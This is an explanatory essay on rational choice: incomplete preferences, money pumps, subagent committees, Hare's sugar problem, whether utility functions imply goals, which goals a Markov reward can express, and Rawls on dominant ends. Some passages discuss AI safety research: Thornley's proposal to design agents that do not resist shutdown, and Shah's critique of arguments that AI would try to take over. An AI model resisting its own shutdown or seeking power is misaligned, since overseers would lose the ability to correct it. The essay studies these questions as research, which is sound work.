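If we average the two columns, the egg and the album each score 3, and the egg with a dollar scores 3.05. This ranks the egg with a dollar above the album, which is a preference she doesn't have. Other weights would put the album first or last. Each of these averages is a completion of her preferences, which means it keeps the preferences she has and fills in the gaps.

Mathematicians have worked out when such a set of functions exists. In a model by Francis Anscombe and Aumann, an agent chooses between acts, whose consequences depend on the state of the world. If the agent's preferences are complete and meet some further conditions, one probability distribution and one utility function represent them. Duarte drops Completeness, and also replaces the lotteries that serve as consequences in the original model with possible results of quantum measurements. The agent then finds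 act f at least as good as act g exactly when every function in a certain family scores f at least as high as g. Each function has the form

U(f) = Σₛ p(s) Tr(ρ f(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, ρ describes a quantum system, and Tr(ρ f(s)) is the probability of the measurement result f(s) for that system. The functions in the family differ in p, in ρ or in both, and the agent has a gap wherever they rank two acts differently.

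Without Completeness, Duarte needs an extra assumption. It seems reasonable to require that an agent's comparison of two consequences not depend on the state in which they occur. If a single utility function represents the agent's preferences, it meets this requirement whenever the agent does. But if many functions represent them together, the agent's preferences reflect only the rankings that all the functions share, so the agent can meet the requirement even if some of the functions do not. Duarte therefore has to impose the requirement on the functions directly.

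### A money pump for gaps

Chang also suggested a money pump that works on agents with gaps. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar (A). An exploiter offers her the album (B) in exchange for both. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers to swap the album for the egg without the dollar (A−). Again she has no preference, so she may accept. She then has the egg but has lost the dollar, even though she knew about both offers in advance.

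She doesn't have to do this, since she could also refuse either offer without going against her preferences. Gustafsson admits that this makes it a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may end up only swapping an album for an egg and a dollar. Still, it would be odd if she could rationally throw the dollar away.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option one likes less than something one has already turned down. The woman turned down the egg with a dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so her past choice only decides between options that her preferences leave unranked. The academic in the earlier money pump, by contrast, could stick to her plan only by refusing a contract she preferred.

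Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to go against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. The policy could make it go against a strict preference only by ruling out B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leaving C, even though the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. It would have foreseen that both B and C were worse than A and taken A, so this case never arises. The proof extends to longer series of choices. An agent that doesn't know what is coming may still lose something, but Thornley would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

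Gustafsson objects that past options should not matter. Once the woman has the album, she can no longer get the egg and a dollar. She can only choose between the album and the egg, and she has no preference between them, so she may take the egg. He thinks her mistake was to accept the album, because she risked ending up with something worse than she had and had no chance of getting anything she preferred. On his view, a rational agent with gaps in her preferences would refuse the first offer.

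But Gustafsson has another pump for cautious agents. Suppose the woman has the egg, and an exploiter will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the last offer, she chooses between the album less $1 and keeping the egg for free. None of the sums involved is large enough to make her rank the egg against the album, so she might accept or refuse. The third offer would give her the album. Refusing it could leave her with the album less $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would cautiously accept. At the second offer, then, she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could leave her with the egg less $2, and could not get her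 anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg she could have kept for free by refusing all four.

Thornley's policy would protect her. If she had refused the album, she would not later accept the album less $1. If she had refused to pay $1, she would not later pay $2. Refusing the first offer would leave her with either the egg or the album, so she has no reason to pay.

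Gustafsson agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required her to follow a policy like this. But he doesn't see why it would, because the only thing wrong with the album less $1 was that she could have had the album for nothing, and by the last offer she no longer can. He may well be right, but she can follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it. If she is certain that she will, she can safely refuse to pay. Gustafsson thinks the cautious choice is required even then, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later. But he allows that it can depend on what she expects to do, and she expects to end up with the egg or the album at no cost. The argument is therefore weak as a prediction about capable AI systems, since they could avoid the loss without giving up any preference.

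### Committees and contracts

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), compares an agent that leaves some options unranked to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee prefers a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with one, and prefers either topping to plain cheese. But it will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. No series of trades can leave the committee with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with, because each member rejects any trade that would make them worse off. Wentworth explains that such committees can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences don't go in a circle.

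Wentworth's main real-world example is financial markets. It is very hard to make money at a market's expense, yet a market generally has no utility function. What it does at given prices depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. It can't have a preference between two distributions, because the traders who would lose from a change would not agree to it. He suggests that human minds may also be more like committees than single maximisers.

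Wentworth changed his mind four years later. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee have reason to sign a contract that gives the committee a utility function. In the paper's example, he and Lorell share a pizza, and each assigns a utility to every topping.

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
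| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David have three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. Suppose they have mushroom. Both would rather have pepperoni, but they may never get a direct offer of it. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they agree that John will allow the first swap if David allows the second. Together they now rank all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

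David would lose from this deal if he and John could often swap anchovy for pepperoni but seldom mushroom for anchovy. They can fix this by having each promise take effect only with some probability. Raising the probability for John's promise gets them anchovy more often, and raising it for David's gets them anchovy less often, so they can choose the two probabilities to get anchovy exactly as often as before. The deal then only gives them pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both want. The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. If no such trio is left, we can treat any remaining gaps as indifference and write down a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit themselves to complete ones.

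Thornley objects that this assumes a short-sighted rule, under which John and David veto any swap that is immediately worse for them, whatever it might lead to. An agent that looked ahead and knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow would accept the anchovy. It could then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni, and neither is worse than any other option it had. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know what it has missed, so it will have no reason to change its preferences.

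Wentworth and Lorell note that their committee is oddly inconsistent, since its members think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this would make sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system, had shaped the agent's preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts that a designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. But a designer who wanted to leave them incomplete could make the agent look ahead instead.

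### Whether the gaps close over time

Thornley would like to keep gaps, where an agent leaves two options unranked, because he hopes to use them to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. An agent that is indifferent between A and B will give up a little to get an improved version of B rather than A. If it has a gap between them instead, it can decline to give up anything for either version of B. An AI system with such gaps between being shut down sooner and later might not use resources to hasten or delay its shutdown.

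Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to prove that agents can have gaps in their preferences without suffering avoidable losses. He starts from a rule by Bradley (2015). *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* argues that rationality requires neither Completeness nor full Transitivity, only that an agent's preferences never form a circle that includes a strict preference. Bradley's rule is to discard every option that is worse than some other option, and then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker, under which the agent avoids any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

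Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule will not carry out a plan when they prefer another they could have followed, even if their choices involve chance. For agents who pick a new plan at every step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Agents who reason backwards from the last choice can do without this assumption, but they need the tie-breaker because Bradley's rule alone would not always keep them from carrying out a worse plan.

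A remaining worry is that such an agent will rule out more and more options as it makes choices, until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. He also considers agents who encounter options they had never thought of. None of the gaps in their preferences close if no new options appear, and if new ones do appear, there is a permanent limit on how many gaps can close.

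A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule fully completes the agent's preferences at the first step. We could not tell from a single series of choices whether the agent had a gap or a preference, but we could tell by giving it other choices, such as the chance to pay for an improved version of B. Thornley concedes, however, that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If it acquired a preference for A over B, it would start choosing A, which it already finds acceptable.

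### Hare's sugar problem

Wentworth also replied to Thornley that an agent that looks ahead may not know which offers it will get. John and David might accept anchovy and never get the chance to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley answered that the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a gamble and compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom. But it isn't obvious how to compare gambles if we can't rank their outcomes.

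The philosopher Caspar Hare described the central problem in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the box on the right. The woman can take one box.

| | Egg on the right | Album on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Left box | Album | Egg |

It seems obvious that she should take the right box. She has an even chance of the egg or the album whichever box she picks, and only the right box has a dollar in it. Hare also compares this with a case in which a single box contains either the egg or the album, and she can take it with or without a dollar. She should clearly take the dollar, and her chances of getting the egg or the album are the same as in the two-box case.

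On the other hand, if she could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference. She would see either the egg and a dollar in one box and the album in the other, or the album and a dollar in one box and the egg in the other. Either way, the dollar isn't enough to make her prefer one box. If she knows that she would have no preference once she had all the facts, it is hard to see why she must have one now.

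Sets of utility functions show how both arguments arise. Suppose a dollar always adds 0.1 to u₁ and nothing to u₂, so the album with a dollar scores 1.1 on u₁ and 5 on u₂. The left box then has an expected utility of 3 on both functions, while the right box has 0.5 × 5.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 3.1 on u₁ and 3 on u₂. She prefers the right box if she compares expected utilities, but she has a gap if she compares the boxes' contents in either column of the table.

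Hare leans towards a view he calls prospectism, on which she may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of her preferences. Every completion ranks an item with a dollar above the same item without one, so she must take the right box.

Bales and colleagues think she may take either box. They hold that an agent may always choose an option if its outcome will be no worse than the alternative's, however things turn out. They deny that the dollar clearly counts in favour of the right box, because she can get it only by giving up something else of great value. To show that we can't always weigh the parts of an outcome separately, they describe someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes will hold a voucher for suits and which will hold a voucher for casual clothes.

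| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher, a suit and $1 | Casual voucher and $1 |
| Left box | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit voucher |

He can't rank the two vouchers, but he would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything that includes the suit voucher, because he would then have clothes for every occasion. So he should take the left box, even though both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar in it.

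This shows that a thing's value can depend on what comes with it. A suit is worth more to him if he also has casual clothes, but nothing in Hare's problem suggests that a dollar is worth more with the egg than with the album.

Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare. They reject the argument about looking inside the boxes, because we shouldn't always adopt an attitude now just because we know we will have it later. Suppose the woman can bet on heads or on tails, for the same prize. She should be indifferent between the bets now, even though she knows that after the toss she will prefer whichever bet won.

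They also argue that someone can reasonably prefer one gamble to another without preferring any outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. A candidate might be unable to rank the first job against either package. But if each extra dollar matters as much to her as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, she should still prefer the first job to the gamble, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days.

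Someone might strengthen the principle that Bales and colleagues rely on, and say that an agent should prefer a gamble if it will never turn out worse than the alternative and might turn out better. This would also be a problem for Thornley's reply about the pizzas, because accepting the anchovy never turns out worse than keeping the mushroom, and turns out better if the agent gets pepperoni. But Francis and Gustafsson show that the stronger principle leads to circular preferences. An example with three gambles and three equally likely states shows how.

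| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| G₂ | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| G₃ | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1, and the woman can't rank their outcomes in the other two states, so the principle implies that she should prefer G₁ to G₂. For similar reasons, it implies that she should prefer G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁.

Their positive argument for taking the dollar uses an apple, an orange and some poison. Someone can't rank the apple against the orange but prefers either to the poison. If a fair coin decides whether she gets the apple or the poison, she shouldn't care which side gives which. The same is true of the orange and the poison. They then compare four gambles, again with equally likely states.

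| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G₂ | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G₃ | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G₄ | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each row differs from the one above only in that the poison has changed places with a piece of fruit. She should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by Transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. Both give poison in state 3, so she can ignore that state and should be indifferent between getting the apple on heads and the orange on tails, and getting them the other way round. If we add a dollar to both outcomes of one of these gambles, she should prefer that gamble. The same reasoning applies to the egg and the album, so the woman should take the right box.

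The step that ignores state 3 depends on Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which allows an agent comparing two gambles to ignore any state in which both gambles give the same outcome. Allais's choices also violate this principle. Someone who thinks those choices are rational could therefore reject the argument and still take the left box.

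## Does having a utility function mean having a goal?

Writers who expect capable AI systems to have utility functions usually also expect them to have goals, in the ordinary sense of steering the world towards some outcome and gathering the resources to reach it. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that having a utility function doesn't imply having such goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

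### The twitching robot

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left or right once each second. In its first two seconds, it twitches left, then right. This is one of four possible histories, which we can score as follows.

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 |
| Left, right | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 |

The robot has produced the history with the highest utility. The same construction works when chance is involved. Suppose someone tosses a coin after the first twitch, and the robot then twitches right on heads and left on tails. We give a history a utility of 1 if the robot follows its dispositions throughout, and 0 otherwise. Acting on its dispositions then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and any other way of acting has less.

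This robot doesn't seem to have a goal. It won't look for spare parts so that it can keep twitching. If it breaks down next week, we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which that happens.

Shah criticises the idea that decision theory alone shows advanced AI to be dangerous. He asks us to imagine a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything. Most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are about gambles, so in that world they would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. It would be very odd if transitivity implied that the AI would try to take over.

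Shah makes a similar point about the worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to the histories we like and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. The worst that mistake can lead to is a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense if the function is wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, but a function of that kind already describes a goal.

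### How finely may we describe outcomes?

In Shah's construction, the outcomes are whole histories, so two different courses of action never lead to the same outcome. Describing outcomes in more detail can also make circular preferences consistent. The academic swapped contract A for C, then C for B, and then paid $20 to get A back. She went in a circle only if she ended up with what she had at the start. If "A" and "A after holding C" are different outcomes, a utility function fits all her choices.

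| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| B after holding C | 2 |
| A after holding C, less $20 | 3 |

Each swap now takes her to something she likes better, so the dean has only sold her what she wanted. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because he wanted to see Paris for a while and then go home.

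The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses what coherence could mean for behaviour over time. He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, she may like histories with round trips, and no behaviour could count as incoherent. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, each with a fixed value, she has wasted $150, since she could have stayed in San Francisco.

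But some ordinary goals are about what happens over time, not the state of the world at one moment. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment can show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't get what he wants if he played only the last note and falsely believed he had played the rest.

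The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and remembers the trip. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, even though he now has a memory of refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. Ngo concludes that behaviour is coherent only relative to the features of outcomes that people find important. He prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective. He has since lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he used, but he stands by his overall argument.

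To limit how finely we may describe outcomes, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He discusses a man who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the man can only choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem reasonable, and they don't form a circle if staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home.

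The man might instead distinguish the outcomes by what else was on offer. Suppose he prefers mountaineering even to "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative". His preferences are now circular, but no one can exploit them, because he can never choose between those two outcomes. If he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be the only alternative. Gustafsson answers that the man may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative he turned down. The outcome is therefore "staying at home without being a coward". The man could face a choice between that and mountaineering, so a money pump can work on him.

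By the same rule, "A" and "A after holding C" are the same outcome unless a rational person could care about having held C. The customer could care about having been to Paris, because the trip leaves memories. The academic has only swapped contracts across a desk and lost $20, which gives her no such reason to tell the two outcomes apart, so her preferences are circular after all.

The axioms now rule out some behaviour again, but only because we have judged some concerns reasonable and others unreasonable. Someone who agrees with Hume that no preference is contrary to reason can't make that judgement. If rationality never requires indifference, every difference between outcomes counts, and no behaviour violates the axioms. Gustafsson made a similar concession when he argued that caring about keeping to a plan for its own sake is irrational. The concession matters more here, because none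 of his money pumps would work without some limit on how we describe outcomes.

A less demanding rule would count only the differences the agent cares about. The academic might admit that having held C means nothing to her. But to apply this rule, we would have to know what she cares about, so we couldn't show that she is inconsistent from her behaviour alone.

### What the critics of Shah's argument add

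*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Other critics have suggested what that connection might be.

Wentworth agrees that we can represent any system as maximising something we made up to fit it. That doesn't mean every system efficiently uses money, energy or anything else we chose beforehand. We could invent a utility function that favours the exact trades Alice made with her fruit, but she would still be three apples short. If we decide to count apples and oranges before we watch her trade, the claim that she wastes none of them could be false, so we learn something if it's true. The claim that an agent reliably brings about some particular state of affairs far away from it could also be false, and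 it is false of the twitching robot.

This makes the claim informative but harder to defend. An agent that doesn't care about apples can waste them without being irrational. Wentworth acknowledges that a powerful agent might produce huge amounts of a resource and then use it inefficiently. He knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately efficient.

Other critics think Shah attacked a claim that Yudkowsky never made. On their reading, Yudkowsky meant that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right model of how it will pursue them. Shah accepts this, but he says we still need a reason to think the agent has goals. There may well be one, since people want AI systems that get things done and often train them by grading the results. A system that preferred going in circles would get poor grades, so training would tend to remove that preference. But this is a fact about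 how people build AI systems, and we can't derive it from the axioms.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks the axioms matter more than this. Even if they don't rule out any behaviour, they could make some behaviour more likely. An outsider may find a utility function that fits what an agent does, but this doesn't show that the agent is satisfying its own preferences well. Her argument assumes that preferences are real and inside the agent, as in the realist reading of utility.

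One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, then it is wasting its owner's money and has a reason, by its own preferences, to change.

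Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Pressure to become more consistent can come from the agent itself, its developers or competition with other agents. Grace expects this pressure to leave an agent's concerns mostly unchanged. An agent that values a red ball sometimes at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin, or to start wanting an elaborate sequence of red and blue balls. Once it is consistent, it will also waste fewer balls, as a company wastes less effort once it stops alternating between three chief executives with different plans. It will therefore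 usually pursue its goals more effectively.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. She also says the argument may not apply to something without preferences. The agents in her examples already want ordinary things, such as money or balls, and she gives good reasons to expect them to get better at obtaining them. The twitching robot has no such desires, and the pressure gives it no reason to acquire any.

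### Which goals can a reward express?

Even if a utility function need not describe a goal, we might still be able to describe every goal with numbers. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step. It learns by trial and error to maximise the expected total, usually giving less weight to later rewards. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising reward in this way. Researchers usually assume that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

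*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a construction similar to Shah's. For any fixed rule that specifies what an agent does in each state, we can make following the rule optimal by giving the agent +1 whenever it follows the rule and −1 whenever it doesn't. But many goals allow more than one acceptable way of acting.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for some tasks, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable way of acting above every unacceptable one. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

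A simpler case shows why. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and we want it to press a different colour each time. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ those in the second. The acceptable sequences earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, while the unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Each pair has the same total, so the acceptable sequences can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

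Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, or rules for acting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some of the sets had no reward that could express them. This happened more often when the policies in a set were less alike.

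*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals a reward can express. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function, and we can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but to calculate them, we may have to remember everything that has happened.

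A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. It implies that for any step t and any history h that might follow it,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight given to what comes after it. An earlier step can therefore reduce the difference in value between two continuations, but it can't reverse which is better. The two buttons violate this axiom, because blue is the better second choice after red, and red is the better second choice after blue.

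We can solve this problem by including the first colour in the description of the state. The agent is then in either "the second room after red" or "the second room after blue", and the reward can depend on which. This is like distinguishing A from A after holding C, and it also has a drawback. If the state includes the whole history, a Markov reward can express any goal that satisfies the original four axioms. But the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that Abel and colleagues doubt whether agents could learn from such rewards.

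Attitudes to risk can also make the past matter. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. An agent that ranks policies by their average total minus three times the variance prefers the second policy, which scores 1 rather than 0.75. No Markov reward can express this policy unless the state includes the first reward.

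Some goals violate the original axioms, and describing the state in more detail doesn't fix this. For example, a delivery company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above.

| Plan | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B isn't safe enough. But an even chance of B or C has an expected safety score of 0, which is acceptable, and expected earnings of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an even chance of A or C. The company therefore prefers the gamble with B to the gamble with A, which violates Independence.

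According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), the goals of living things have this form. A fixed formula could combine drives such as hunger and thirst into one number, but each drive also sets a minimum that the organism must meet. That minimum violates Independence only if it applies to an expected amount, as in the delivery company's case. An animal dies of thirst when it actually gets too little water, and a utility function can give a very low score to every history in which that happens.

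Later results suggest that goals no Markov reward can express are common. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that such rewards can express almost no tasks of three kinds: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals with incomparable values. No reward function could represent the preferences of the woman who couldn't rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album.

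Markov rewards have no obvious replacement. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Two of them are linear temporal logic, whose formulas can require an agent to reach a door eventually and never touch a fire, and reward machines, which track progress through a task. Each can express a task that the other can't.

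Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences because two reward functions can differ in form and still mean the same thing. Like a utility function, a single reward can represent many concerns. The designer of a driverless taxi can combine safety, punctuality and energy use in one number by deciding how much of each to give up for the others. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's proof that rewards made of several numbers can express goals that a single number can't, but they note that these additional goals violate at least one of the five axioms.

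## Why is a single purpose hard to justify?

The designer of a driverless taxi has to weigh punctuality against safety, but an agent with one purpose would never face this problem. Some philosophers have therefore thought that a person can't choose rationally among many aims unless those aims all serve a single higher one.

### The need for a common measure

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, argued that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Many people also value truth, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sake. But they sometimes have to choose between these ideals, and to decide how far to pursue them when doing so causes suffering, as in experiments on live animals. Unless they think happiness is worth nothing, they need a standard that compares these ideals with happiness as well as with each other. The only such standard Sidgwick could find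 was happiness itself, so he concluded that we should value everything else according to how much happiness it brings to sentient beings.

People who accept Sidgwick's principle don't have to think about happiness all day. Someone who did would miss many pleasures, such as those of kindness, which we feel only if we really want other people to be happy. Sidgwick expects people to be happier if they pursue truth or beauty for its own sake, and he uses happiness to decide how far each pursuit should go. A person could live by his principle and still have a varied life.

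A single purpose also makes for a simpler theory. Suppose someone claims that accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and close relationships are good in themselves. We can ask why these five are on the list and virtue isn't. If the answer is that the five share some feature, that feature looks like the one thing that makes them good, and the list has become a theory with a single value. But Heathwood (2015) points out in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that we can also ask a hedonist why pleasure is the only good, and it isn't clear that the hedonist has a better answer. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka agrees that a theory is more appealing if it unifies our values. But he doesn't think this entitles us to ignore values that seem compelling, and he sees no reason to expect the facts about value to be simple.

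### Dominant ends

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) explains the appeal of a single purpose in much the same way, but rejects the idea. He distinguishes a dominant end, to which a person subordinates every other aim, from an inclusive end, a plan that contains many aims and puts them in order.

One of his examples is a traveller who can't decide between Paris and Rome. She may realise that she really wants to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is better for that. But if she wants to see both the most famous museum and the most famous church in Christendom, further thought may not help, and she will just have to choose. If she had a dominant end, all her smaller aims would be means to it, so only a lack of information or a difficult calculation could leave her undecided.

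It is hard to say what the dominant end could be. Rawls thinks a person is happy when a rational plan for their life is going well. On this view, happiness can't be the dominant end, because people need a plan before they can be happy, and the dominant end is supposed to tell them which plan to choose.

A definite goal such as wealth or political power would settle what to choose. But a goal used this way is a dominant end, which means it takes absolute precedence over everything else. Rawls calls giving wealth or power that much priority inhuman. Someone whose dominant end was wealth, for example, would never give up any of it for a friend unless the friendship brought in more money than it cost.

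According to Rawls, a single religious purpose can seem less extreme than it is because it is vague. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, held that people should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only if it helps them serve God. Thomas Aquinas allowed play and jokes as long as they did not interfere with reaching the vision of God. If God is a moral being, serving God means doing what God intends. Where neither revelation nor reason makes that clear, believers have to weigh conflicting principles like everyone else.

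A dominant end is either too vague to settle hard choices or too narrow to be worth giving up everything else for. Rawls concedes that subordinating every aim to one end doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice, or at least not what he calls the counting principles, such as choosing the more effective means to an end. But he says that "it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad." In his view, human good is varied because people's aims are varied, and someone with a dominant end sacrifices the rest of themselves to one aim in order to be systematic.

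Broader ends, such as wellbeing, face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that "wellbeing" may just be a name for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If so, people who say that only wellbeing matters still have to weigh these against one another. Chang has made a similar point about theories with a single value. They explain the complexity of our choices less well when that value is simpler, but making it more complex makes them more like theories with several values.

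The kind of person Rawls describes, who cares only about one dominant end, could satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A milder version, who puts one end first but uses other aims to break ties, would violate Continuity, because this person would not accept even a tiny risk to the dominant end for any gain in the others.

Rawls appeals to a judgement about human beings that is hard to dispute. People who adopted a dominant end would have to suppress most of what they care about. His argument has less force against a machine whose only aim has ever been to make paperclips, because it has no other aims to suppress. We would need a different argument to show that its goal is irrational in itself.

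### Pleasure as a method of choice

Rawls thinks hedonists arrive at pleasure by elimination. They believe that rational choice requires a dominant end, and they see that it can't be happiness in his sense or a goal such as wealth. So they choose agreeable feeling, a quality shared by smelling roses, tasting chocolate and having one's love returned. This seems to avoid both sides of the dilemma. People find pleasure in all sorts of activities, so hedonists don't seem like fanatics. And if pleasure is a feeling with a definite intensity and duration, they can in theory work out which plan contains the most.

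Rawls has two objections to hedonism. First, if pleasure is definite enough to measure, then caring about nothing else is as unbalanced as caring only about power. Second, hedonists still have to make difficult comparisons. Aristotle thought a good man would prefer a year of noble life to many humdrum years, and Petrarch claimed that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. To decide whether they were right, we need to know how to weigh intensity against duration, and pleasure against pain, and we can't learn that from the feelings themselves.

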